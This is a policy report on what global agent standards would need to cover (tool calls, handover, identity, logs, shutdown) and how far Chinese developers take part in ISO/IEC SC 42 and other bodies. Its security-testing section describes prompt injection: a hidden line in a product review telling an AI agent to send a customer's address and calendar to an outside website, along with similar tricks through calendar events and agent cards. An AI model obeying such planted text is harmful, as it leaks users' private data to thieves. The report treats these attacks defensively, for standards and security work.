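# Obstacles to including Chinese AI developers in international technical standards for agentic AI

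## What is an agent standard, and what would it mean to include Chinese developers?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools or acting on other systems, with limited human direction. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the same running shoes as last year for under 100 euros, with delivery on a day when someone is home. The agent searches a few shops, checks the user's calendar, picks an offer, fills in the address and pays with a stored card, whereas a chatbot would only recommend shoes. To complete the purchase, the agent uses the systems of a shop, a calendar service and a bank, which may all be run by companies other than the agent's developer.

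The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says an AI agent usually consists of a general-purpose AI model plus "scaffolding", the tools and code that give the model a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists email, calendars and shopping among agents' current uses. Chinese officials have a similar idea of agents. In May 2026 three Chinese government agencies issued guidelines on agents, as Xinhua reported in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A commentary on the guidelines from the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026) ("Why set rules for 'AI that does work'?"), defines an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute on its own, and gives ticket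 booking as an example.

The Chinese terms for an AI agent are less settled than the idea itself. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy, sorts the common terms into two groups. Some use *dàilǐ*, a word for a representative who acts on another's behalf, while others, such as *zhìnéngtǐ* ("intelligent entity"), stress autonomy. An agent both represents someone and acts autonomously, which is roughly why it needs rules. A shop, for example, must decide whether to trust software that acts alone but spends someone else's money.

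### What a standard does

A technical standard is a published specification or set of requirements that many organisations agree to follow, usually by choice. Standards let a phone bought in one country connect to a network in another. When an AI agent visits an online shoe shop, the shop would want to know whether it is a customer's agent or a fraudster's script, who authorised the payment, and who is responsible if the agent orders forty pairs by mistake. If every developer handles these matters in its own way, the shop has to build a separate connection for each make of agent or block them all. NIST worries that the market will fragment in this way and that agents will spread slowly because they cannot work with the systems around them. Standards also matter for safety because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents act directly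 on the systems they connect to, so no single actor can ensure that they are reliable and secure.

The term "agent standard" can refer to either a protocol or a safety or management requirement. A protocol defines the messages that systems exchange, so that products from different makers can work together. It sets the format of requests, the replies allowed and where credentials go. MCP and A2A are the best-known agent protocols. A safety or management requirement governs how a product or its maker behaves. For example, an agent might have to ask its user before spending above a set amount, or a developer might have to keep logs and test each release against attacks. ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how organisations manage information security, is a familiar example from outside AI.

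Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, similarly distinguish technical interoperability, where systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, where different countries' rules overlap enough for a company to satisfy several at once. The distinction matters a good deal for Chinese developers because companies that distrust each other can still share a message format fairly comfortably. If an agent breaks the protocol, the connection usually fails and both sides notice. A skipped safety test may have no visible effect for a long time, so sharing a safety requirement also takes conformity assessment (testing or certification that a product meets the standard) whose results both companies believe.

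### Two routes to a standard

One route is through the formal standards bodies, international organisations in which countries are the members or hold the deciding votes. The three that matter most are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In ISO and IEC, each country acts through a national body, which sends experts and casts the vote. China's is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a state agency. Companies such as Alibaba and Google have no vote in ISO. ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, which had issued 17 standards and reports by March 2024 and had 27 more in progress, according to *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024).

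The other route is the industry consortium, a private association in which companies write specifications together, often with rights that depend on the fee each pays. One example is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts MCP. Some organisations fall between the two routes, and *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) calls them quasi-formal. They include the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols, and the engineers' association IEEE.

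A formal standard gets its authority from a vote, after drafts, comments and ballots that commonly take years, while other specifications tend to get theirs from use. A company publishes working code, developers adopt it because others already have, and by the time a committee meets there may be little left to decide. Use matters for formal standards too. Kerry calls adoption in the marketplace the main test of a standard's quality, whoever wrote it, and many formally approved standards fail that test. A specification can also take both routes, since ISO and IEC let approved outside organisations submit a finished specification for a ballot.

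Even in a field moving this fast, formal votes on standards probably matter alongside actual use, mainly because trade law can let a technical committee's ballot shape the law of countries that sent nobody to the meetings. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are bound by the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. Under its Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it, if one exists or is nearly finished, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. A parallel duty covers procedures for testing and certification. So if Brazil regulated how shopping agents in consumer devices identify themselves, and a suitable ISO standard existed, Brazilian officials would have to start from the ISO text or be ready to defend departing from it.

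The rule binds governments only when they regulate, and companies remain free to follow any specification. It covers products, so an agent sold purely as an online service may well fall outside it. The agreement also recognises national security as a legitimate purpose for a regulation. It does not list the bodies whose standards count as international; the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* refers instead to six principles for developing such standards, including openness and consensus. A consortium could try to meet them. Teleanu found that, in practice, governments and companies generally take the agreement to mean the standards of ISO, IEC and ITU, and many therefore concentrate their effort there.

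### Who the Chinese developers are

The United States has a handful of companies at the frontier of AI. China has dozens with competitive models, as Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out, and the ones best known abroad (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu) are by Gul's account minor players on the Chinese map. A planning academy's count, reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese Cities Use Local Strengths to Play Leading Role* (2026), credits Chinese companies with 60 of the 169 landmark models launched from January 2025 to September 2026, against 94 for American ones. These are the developers that matter most for agent standards:

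| Company | Origin or main business | Models and agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | Qwen models; Qwen-Agent |
| DeepSeek | Side project of a hedge fund | DeepSeek models |
| ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | Doubao models; Coze Studio |
| Tencent | Messaging and games | Hunyuan models; Youtu-Agent |
| Baidu | Web search | Ernie models |
| Moonshot | AI start-up | Kimi models |
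| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Spun out of Tsinghua University | GLM models; AutoGLM |
| MiniMax | AI start-up | MiniMax models |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and chips | Pangu models |
| Xiaomi | Phones and household devices | MiMo models |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat models |

The last two rows show why the list can't be treated as fixed. A standards group that invited the best-known Chinese labs in early 2025 would have missed both Xiaomi and Meituan. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many models. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month.

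Huawei trains models, but its influence in standards comes from telecoms, where it and other Chinese network equipment makers and operators have spent many years on mobile technology committees. Most of the companies in the table have no such history. Headcounts can therefore be misleading, because a working group on agents may have many Chinese members, nearly all of them from telecoms and hardware, without including the people who train the models.

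A developer's nationality can be unclear. Manus, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s example of a general agent, can search the web, write software and buy things online. It came from a Singapore-based firm, though a Tencent-backed start-up in Wuhan had developed it, according to DigiChina. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of who makes and uses open models, Lambert and Brand (2026) assign each model to the country where its maker has its headquarters, and acknowledge that this is an imperfect proxy. It is still the most workable rule for standards, because the location of a company's headquarters usually determines which national body represents it and which country's export laws apply to it.

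### Why include them, and why hesitate

The simplest argument for including Chinese developers is that their systems already interact with other developers' systems. On November 4, 2026, Apple began testing its Apple Intelligence features in China with Alibaba's Qwen inside parts of Siri, as Lucia (2026) reports in *Apple's China AI partner has had a rough ride*. Outside China, this interaction happens mostly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones, and about 70% of new models built on existing ones had a Chinese base. Alibaba accounts for most of this. Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026 by mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227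 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single family of models.

Downloads are a crude measure because automated software tests fetch the same files repeatedly. This inflates the totals, especially for small models, where Qwen is strongest. But OpenRouter's figures, which measure text processed, are consistent with the download data. Among the open models that Lambert and Brand tracked there, the Chinese share passed 70% by January 2026.

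A harder problem for the argument is who would have to follow the standard. When a firm in Lyon downloads Qwen and builds a shopping agent on it, the firm chooses the protocol and holds the agent's credentials, and Alibaba may never know that the agent exists. Alibaba does not have to help write that part of a standard. But the developer's training largely determines how reliably a model produces correctly formed requests to a tool, and how it reacts when a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack it. Requirements on those points will be weak if the makers of the most widely copied models do not help write them.

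The case for caution is mostly about the Chinese state's role in standard-setting. Kerry describes the Chinese system as state-driven, with government agencies organising the companies that do the technical work, whereas industry leads in the American system. Teleanu reports a concern that China wants to remake international standard-setting along the same lines, and mentions two Chinese proposals at the ITU that alarmed critics, one for a redesigned internet protocol and one on facial recognition in video surveillance. Teleanu considers the concern legitimate but adds that China could succeed only if other participants failed to oppose it. That supports taking part in standards bodies at least as much as it supports excluding anyone from them. The US government also has ambitions of its own, and NIST's agent initiative is openly meant to help cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

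### Five levels of inclusion

People who argue about whether Chinese developers are "included" in a standard are often talking about different things. Teleanu separates attending meetings from contributing, drafting and leading. Adding one level below these and one above gives a usable scale:

1. Access to the text. The developer can obtain and read the specification, ideally in draft as well as in final form.
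2. Attendance. Its staff can join the meetings, mailing lists and online discussions where the work happens.
3. Technical contribution. They can propose wording, code or test results, and the group considers these on their merits.
4. A vote or editorship. The developer, or the national body that represents it, helps to decide what goes into the text. Editors count here because whoever holds the pen settles many details that never reach a ballot.
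5. Adoption in products. The developer builds the standard into what it ships.

Even the lowest level of inclusion can fail, for foreign developers as well as Chinese ones. In March 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, reportedly released a standard on agents for software engineering that it had prepared with more than 20 Chinese companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei. DigiChina could find no public copy of the full text, so a foreign developer who wanted to comply would not have known what the standard required.

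A company does not have to reach these levels in order. A developer can read an open protocol and adopt it without having any say in how it changes later. Another may sit on a committee for years, vote for the resulting standard, and then ship something different. The claim that Chinese developers are excluded from a standard can therefore be true at the fourth level and, at the same time, false at the first and fifth. For each obstacle, the later sections assess which level it affects and whether it blocks that level or only makes it slower and more expensive to reach.

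## What would a global standard for AI agents have to cover?

Suppose the Lyon firm runs its Qwen-based shopping agent on its own computers, and a customer sends it to buy last year's running shoes for under 100 euros. No French shop still has them, but a shop in Oregon does, and it has its own sales agent. The purchase depends on a Chinese model, a French agent, an American shop and the customer's bank. No single standard covers all of it. Companies already use working specifications for the early steps, but those for the later steps are much less settled.

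### Calling a tool

The agent starts with the customer's calendar, to find a delivery day. A language model produces text, so other software has to turn that text into a request that the calendar service can process. MCP standardises the request. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and contributed it to AAIF a year later, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced. The agent contains an MCP client and the calendar service runs an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the current rules for how the two interact:

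1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a description of each tool. This has a name (say, "find_free_days"), an explanation in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts, such as a start date and an end date.
3. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and supplies the inputs.
4. The client sends the call. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

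MCP spares the Lyon firm from writing separate code for every calendar service, but it leaves the third step to the model, so Qwen's training matters even here. For instance, MCP keeps no memory of earlier calls. When a shop's server creates a basket, it can return an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model has to repeat each time it adds an item. A model that garbles the identifier gets an error, and a weak model may not recover from it. If an input is wrong, such as a delivery date in the past, MCP lets the server return an explanation that the model can use to correct it.

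The layer that MCP covers is in good shape, given that the protocol is two years old. The current version is dated July 28, 2026, and the maintainers plan to release the next on March 30, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Since the July version, clients no longer have to complete an opening handshake. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so a large service can send it to any of its machines, as Granados explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). The maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

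The main gap in the Model Context Protocol is that it does not ensure that servers label their tools honestly. A server can label a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, or as destructive, and a client may use the label to decide whether to ask the user first. But a server could label a tool read-only and then delete the customer's files, as the protocol's maintainers acknowledged in a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients therefore must not rely on a server's labels unless there is another reason to trust the server.

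### Finding the shop's agent and handing over the job

The shop in Oregon could offer its stock list and checkout as MCP tools. Its sales agent can do more, such as advise on sizes or arrange a delivery day, but the Lyon agent then has to hand it part of the job. A2A covers this handover between two companies' agents. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, and the project joined MCP at AAIF in August. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for software developers, stresses that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the Lyon agent never sees the shop agent's model, tools or plans.

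What it does see is an agent card, a file that the shop publishes at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the name of the agent and its operator, its skills, the addresses and message formats it accepts, and the way to authenticate. The Lyon agent takes the first format on the card that it can use and asks for one pair in size 43, delivered on Thursday. The shop's agent will usually open a task, with an identifier and a state that both sides can follow:

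- Submitted or working: the shop's agent has the job.
- Input required or authorisation required: the task has paused, perhaps because the shop needs to know the colour or wants proof that the customer agreed to the price.
- Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected: the task is over, and any further message to it produces an error.

These states matter because an agent that could not tell a slow order from a lost one might well buy the shoes twice.

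Version differences can cause failures at this layer. Version 1.0 changed the message format enough to break software written for version 0.3, and an agent that does not state its version counts as a 0.3 agent. If the shop accepts only 1.0, that agent gets an error and the sale fails. Shops can avoid this by supporting both versions.

The guide's second part lists what A2A still lacks. A2A has no standard registry, so the Lyon agent must already know the shop's address or look it up in someone's catalogue. Whoever runs the popular catalogues will strongly influence which agents get business, and the standard doesn't address this. Skills also lack standard meanings. The card describes them in free text, tags and examples, so a model has to guess whether "athletic footwear" includes the shoes in question.

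A thief can also copy the shop's card and change only the address, so that orders and payment details go elsewhere. Version 1.0 counters this with exact rules for signing cards. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. Ghumare points out that the client must still determine alone whether that key belongs to an honest shoe shop.

### Who authorised the purchase

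The quickest way to let an agent pay for a purchase is to give it the customer's password and card number. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent security, reports that people commonly give agents their credentials. The shop's and the bank's records then show the customer acting in person, so if the wrong quantity arrives, nobody can tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer ordered that amount.

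A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity, with credentials that show which agent is acting, who made it and for whom it acts. The customer signs in at the bank and approves a limited permission. The bank then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request. OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons on many websites, already supports this, and MCP builds on it. A good token for the shoe purchase would cover one payment of up to 100 euros to one shop and expire within the hour. Binding the token to a secret key that only the agent holds would make a stolen copy useless. The bank could revoke the permission early by refusing the token.

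This arrangement works less well for cross-border shopping. The Lyon agent may pass part of the job to a helper agent, which should have narrower permission than its own. Revoking the Lyon agent's permission must then revoke the helper's too. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would pass a permission's limits from one agent to the next. Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is also designed for a person to approve access in a browser, which the protocol's August 2026 roadmap describes as a poor fit for agents whose users are absent. The maintainers have made agent identity a priority for coming versions.

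A2A leaves payment to other protocols, including AP2, which Google started and which is now at version 0.2. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a checkout mandate, which fixes what the customer is buying, and a linked payment mandate, which covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy while the customer is away, on instructions approved beforehand. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes sign-in standards, and two of its working groups are continuing the work.

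The US government's main contribution so far is a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, among other things, whether an agent should have one lasting identity or a new one for each task, and how it should prove its authority for a particular action. They also asked how an organisation should issue and revoke an agent's keys and tie its actions back to a human's approval. The NCCoE plans to show in a laboratory, using commercial products, how far existing standards such as OAuth and MCP can meet these needs. The paper proposes no new standard.

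The paper's scope is what matters most for the shoe purchase. The project will begin with agents inside a company, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It sets aside "external agents from untrusted sources", and to a shop in Oregon, the Lyon agent is one of these. Booth and colleagues leave open whether the project will take up consumer agents later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk that November, reports that more than 600 formal responses arrived and still describes the demonstration as planned.

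According to NIST's post, one reason to start with companies is that a shop has little control over the identity of a visiting consumer agent. The shop may not even be able to tell the agent from a person if the customer has shared a password. FIDO is looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes that work as early. Existing standards therefore fit agent identity worst, even though it is the layer that matters most for trade between strangers.

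### Isolation

By now the agent holds a payment token, a home address and the customer's calendar. Isolation means limiting which files, programs and network addresses a running agent can reach, so that a mistake made while buying shoes doesn't affect anything else. Many people run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, and NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and has far more access than it needs. One remedy is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run code without affecting the rest of the machine.

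MCP's maintainers leave this layer to others and recommend sandboxes or network controls to guarantee that a tool can't leak data. NIST reports that specialists are still converging on standard ways to deploy agents. One reader commented under NIST's post that ISO and others are working on standards for agent "harnesses", the software around a model, but gave no details.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, as part of a set meant to put the EU's AI Act into practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) expects a standard on this subject to cover where a system enforces limits on an agent's privileges, and argues for enforcing them outside the model. This makes sense because an attacker who can manipulate a model into making the wrong purchase can probably also get it to ignore its own rules.

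The European set has wider gaps. None of the drafts treats "agent" as a separate category, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design. In early 2026, only the quality management draft had been through public enquiry. The other main drafts were confidential working documents, due for completion in the last quarter of the year. According to Nannini and colleagues, the policy organisation The Future Society concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

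Most of the requirements behind these drafts apply only to high-risk systems. Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that answers customers' questions and changes their orders mainly faces transparency duties and data-protection law, but it becomes high-risk if it takes part in credit or insurance decisions. If the Oregon shop's agent checked the customer's credit and offered payment in instalments, the full set of requirements could apply. The agent would probably not be high-risk if it only took an ordinary card payment for the same shoes.

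Even with a finished isolation standard, the shop couldn't inspect a sandbox in Lyon itself, so it would have to rely on a certificate from someone who had inspected it.

### Logs

If forty pairs do arrive, working out why means combining records from the Lyon firm, the shop and the bank. A2A helps a little because it gives each task an identifier and related tasks a shared one. But the shop's agent may have called several MCP servers to fill the order, and each layer keeps its own records. Ghumare reports that developers complain about this. MCP has also begun to retire its built-in logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year from July 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation directs developers to general software-monitoring tools such as OpenTelemetry.

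That is a reasonable format for a log, but it leaves most of the contents undecided. An investigator would want the customer's original request, the text of each page the agent read, every tool call with its inputs, and the approvals, but a privacy lawyer would want much of that deleted within days. SC 42 has a draft standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which Nannini and colleagues list among the supporting standards for the European set. A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging together with transparency and human oversight. Booth and colleagues ask how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to link each entry to a human's authorisation.

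A purchase across three countries requires agreement on all this, plus a rule on who may demand to see the logs. If the Lyon firm keeps its records for a month and the shop keeps its own for a year, only the shop's records will be available in most disputes.

### Human approval and shutdown

The shop quotes 92 euros for the shoes and 25 for shipping. The customer said "under 100 euros", but it is unclear whether that included shipping. MCP and A2A both provide a way to ask. An MCP server can reply that it needs more input, and the client then gets the customer's answer and repeats the call with it attached. In A2A, the task moves to "authorisation required". Ghumare notes two safeguards in A2A: the change of state does not itself authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later requests.

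The rules on when an agent has to ask for approval are much less settled. Under MCP's rules, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a tool call. In specifications, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an agent that never asks can still conform. AP2's newer mode is meant for purchases made with nobody present.

Having the agent ask the user about everything doesn't solve the problem either. NIST warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading, and acknowledges in its post that standards for this problem may not exist. Some model developers are trying "flight plans", which let a user approve a series of actions at once. For the shoes, one approval might cover the shop, the total price and the delivery day.

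Stopping an agent can require several companies to act. A2A lets the Lyon agent cancel a task, but if the shop has already completed it, the agent gets an error and the customer has to return the shoes. Even a successful cancellation leaves the agent running. To shut it down, the Lyon firm would have to stop the program, the bank would have to refuse its tokens, and every shop with an open order would have to cancel that order. Alibaba couldn't do any of this, because the firm runs its own copy of Qwen. A shutdown standard would need to specify who can give the order to shut down and how quickly the other companies must act on it.

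### Security testing and hidden instructions

While comparing shops, the agent reads a product review. The review's last line, in white text on a white background, instructs any AI agent to send the customer's address and calendar to a certain website. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's.

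The programmer Simon Willison has named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A shopping agent needs all three to do its job. MCP's maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar event's description and used a calendar server together with a tool that runs code. Attackers could also hide instructions in an agent card, since the agent's model reads the card's descriptions and examples before it contacts the shop.

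Conformance tests won't catch any of this. The A2A project's tools check whether an agent's messages have the right form, but a hijacked agent can send correctly formed messages. A security standard would need a set of attacks, a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded, and a pass mark. It would also have to specify what to test. MCP's maintainers point out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. A test of Qwen alone would therefore miss the tools that the Lyon firm added. Testing the finished agent would include those tools, but the result might no longer hold once the firm updated the model.

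Draft standards lag behind the attacks on AI agents. Nannini and colleagues mention a survey of these attacks and a list of the ten main risks from the security group OWASP, both of which appeared too late for the working draft of prEN 18282. Booth and colleagues ask which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit the damage afterwards, but they don't propose answers. CAISI, the NIST centre for AI standards, has issued a separate request for information on securing agents.

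### Incident reporting

If the hidden line works, a thief could have the addresses of 300 customers before the Lyon firm notices. Alibaba would want to know, because other agents built on Qwen may fall for the same trick. So would other shops that display the review, and probably the authorities in at least two countries. MCP and A2A would not alert any of them. The protocols return error messages only to the other party in the exchange, and a hijacked purchase may produce no error at all, in which case the shop's agent would record the task as "completed".

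A reporting standard would have to define what counts as an incident, including whether a failed attack does. It would set a deadline for reports and name their recipients. It would also need a common way of describing weaknesses, so that reports from Lyon and Seoul about the same flaw could be matched. None of the seven main European drafts that Nannini and colleagues list has incident reporting as its named subject, although the one on quality management might well cover a company's own procedures. Prompt reports are also sensitive, since they may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

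### Where compatible messages are not enough

Every layer combines message formats with judgments about acceptable behaviour, in very different proportions.

| Layer | What compatible messages can settle | What needs a shared judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | How to list and call tools | Whose tool descriptions to believe |
| Discovery and handover (A2A) | How to read a card and follow a task | Which catalogues and signatures to trust |
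| Identity and permission (OAuth, AP2) | How to present and check a token or mandate | Who may vouch for an agent, and who can revoke that |
| Isolation | Very little | What an agent may reach, and whose inspection counts |
| Logs (ISO/IEC 24970 draft) | The format of an entry | What to record, for how long, and for whose eyes |
| Approval and shutdown | How to pause, ask and cancel | Which actions need a person, and who can order a stop |
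| Security testing (prEN 18282 draft) | How to record results | Which attacks to try, and what counts as a pass |
| Incident reporting | The layout of a report | What counts as an incident, and who must hear of it |

Such judgments are hard to agree on even among companies from one country. When MCP's developers first discussed labels for risky tools, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a label it could not trust. They compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. By March 2026 there were five competing proposals for more labels. Developers of autonomous agents found confirmation prompts a nuisance, while large companies wanted more labels. The word "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside the user's machine. All the participants the maintainers name in the group handling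 the proposals come from American companies, namely Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic.

Different political systems make this harder, partly because many of the judgments are already law somewhere. The European drafts are meant to implement the AI Act, including its article on human oversight, so a foreign developer who adopts them also adopts choices that European legislators made. China has its own guidelines and national specifications for agents. A global standard could use one country's rule, which the others would resist, or a vague phrase such as "appropriate oversight", which each government could accept and then interpret in its own way.

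A more awkward problem is that whoever controls credentials and logs can misuse them. An authority that can revoke a fraudulent agent's credentials can also cut off a lawful agent for political reasons, and the shop would receive the same message in both cases. Logs detailed enough to settle a dispute over forty pairs of shoes could also show a government what a person reads and buys. Inside one country, a court or a regulator can decide which uses are legitimate. The customer in Lyon, the shop in Oregon and Alibaba have no common authority to do this, so each has to trust institutions it cannot influence.

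Only some judgments divide along political lines. Experts from rival countries could plausibly agree on a test for whether hidden instructions can trick an agent into giving away a payment token, because customers, shops and banks everywhere lose from that kind of theft. They would have much more trouble agreeing on how to judge an agent that refuses to order a banned book, because the refusal complies with the law in one country and fails the user in another.

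## How far do Chinese developers take part in the formal international bodies?

China has taken part in the formal bodies from the start. The committee SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Beijing got to host partly as a consolation, after the American standards institute ANSI won a hotly contested election to run the committee's secretariat. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) reports that the Chinese delegation included Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek and several universities. It is harder to establish whether the people who build Chinese agents take part today.

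### From proposal to published standard

SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI, numbered TS 25568, is a good project to follow because Chinese experts lead it. An ISO/IEC standard normally goes through five stages:

1. Proposal. A national body or the committee itself submits a form that sets out the scope and the reasons for the project. The committee's members usually have 12 weeks to vote. The project needs a two-thirds majority, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five members must also promise to supply experts. Voting on TS 25568 ran from October 29, 2024 to January 22, 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024).
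2. Working draft. A working group of experts writes the text under a project leader or editor. The experts take part in a personal capacity and look for consensus.
3. Committee draft. The national bodies on the committee comment, and the working group has to deal with each comment. This can take several rounds.
4. Enquiry. The draft goes to all ISO and IEC members, including those outside the committee. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
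5. Publication. A further vote comes first if the enquiry led to technical changes.

TS 25568 is a technical specification, a lighter kind of document that needs only the committee's approval and skips the enquiry.

SC 42 had 49 voting members in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), so SAC has one vote in 49. Chinese experts can have much more weight at the second stage, where nobody counts votes and the people who bring proposed text tend to shape the draft.

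### How a Chinese company gets an expert into the room

A company such as DeepSeek can send an engineer to SC 42 only through the domestic committee that SAC set up to mirror it, which is also called SC42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, runs the domestic committee's secretariat. The company joins this committee and nominates an engineer, whom the Chinese side then registers as an international expert. The engineer can then join calls and draft text. The company can argue within China for a position on a ballot, but SAC casts the vote.

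In July 2025 the mirror committee had 602 member companies and 106 experts registered with the international SC 42, according to the *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. Even if every expert came from a different company, more than 80% of the member companies had no expert registered.

A British or American company also has to go through its national body, but the American one, ANSI, is a private organisation, while SAC is part of China's market regulator. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) points out that large companies have other ways to take part. A multinational can pay for experts in several of its offices, and each may then represent a different country. Huawei could do this, but a start-up whose staff all work in Hangzhou can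 take part in ISO only through SAC, and the process is slow.

Other bodies have different entry rules:

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | A Chinese company's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Experts registered by national bodies | National bodies, with one vote each | SAC's mirror committee |
| ITU-T, the standards arm of ITU | Governments, plus companies that pay to be sector members | Governments, though companies have a say on purely technical texts | Sector membership |
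| IETF | Individuals | Working-group chairs judge "rough consensus", and a steering group approves the result | A mailing list |
| W3C, which writes web standards | Member organisations, plus anyone in its community groups | Mainly the members, by consensus | Paid membership, or a free community group |
| IEEE | Individuals or companies, depending on the working group | A ballot of those who signed up | The working group |

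The IETF is the easiest of these bodies to take part in. It maintains OAuth and is developing Transaction Tokens, so its work bears directly on agent identity. An engineer at Zhipu could post a competing draft without approval from the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The draft would still need interest from other participants to advance, and it would expire after six months unless renewed.

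### What the counts measure

Chinese participation in SC 42 is substantial. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts over 100 registered Chinese experts in December 2025, across all five working groups, six joint groups and two temporary groups. SC 42 had more than 800 experts in total, so roughly one in eight was Chinese. Chinese experts had led six published documents and were leading five more.

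Leadership posts are harder to count. ISO/IEC JTC 1's September list has one Chinese officer, the convenor of the working group on computational methods. SESEC also counts that group's secretary and the convenor of the data group as Chinese, but the September list names an American as the data group's convenor. The convenor may have changed in between. Ireland had four posts on the September list, as many as the United States, so the number of posts is a poor guide to national power.

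The largest count comes from China's market regulator, which announced on November 24, 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational, covering areas such as data governance and security, and 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing. Xinhua's report doesn't list the standards or define "led", and the regulator is counting its own work, since SAC is part of it. SESEC's count of 11 Chinese-led documents in SC 42 is well below the 29 foundational standards. Work in other committees, a looser meaning of "led", or a year of new projects could each explain part of the gap.

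The broadest figures come from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. Its researchers used annual reports and archived web pages to count each country's committee secretariats and working-group convenorships in ISO, across all fields. China's total rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-highest of any country. In the IEC, where they counted only secretariats, China's total rose from 6 in 2012 to 15 in 2024, still far behind Germany's 38 and the United States' 27. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 84% of the ISO posts in 2023. China also had fewer posts than would be expected from its numbers of patents and scientific papers, although Chinese subsidies may inflate both measures.

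These figures show who holds office but not whose wording ends up in the standard. The United States Studies Centre notes that better evidence would need voting patterns or submission rates, which ISO and IEC don't publish. Counting by country also hides employers. SC 42's first chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at Huawei when appointed, according to Ding and colleagues, but the committee's list of officers puts Diab under the United States.

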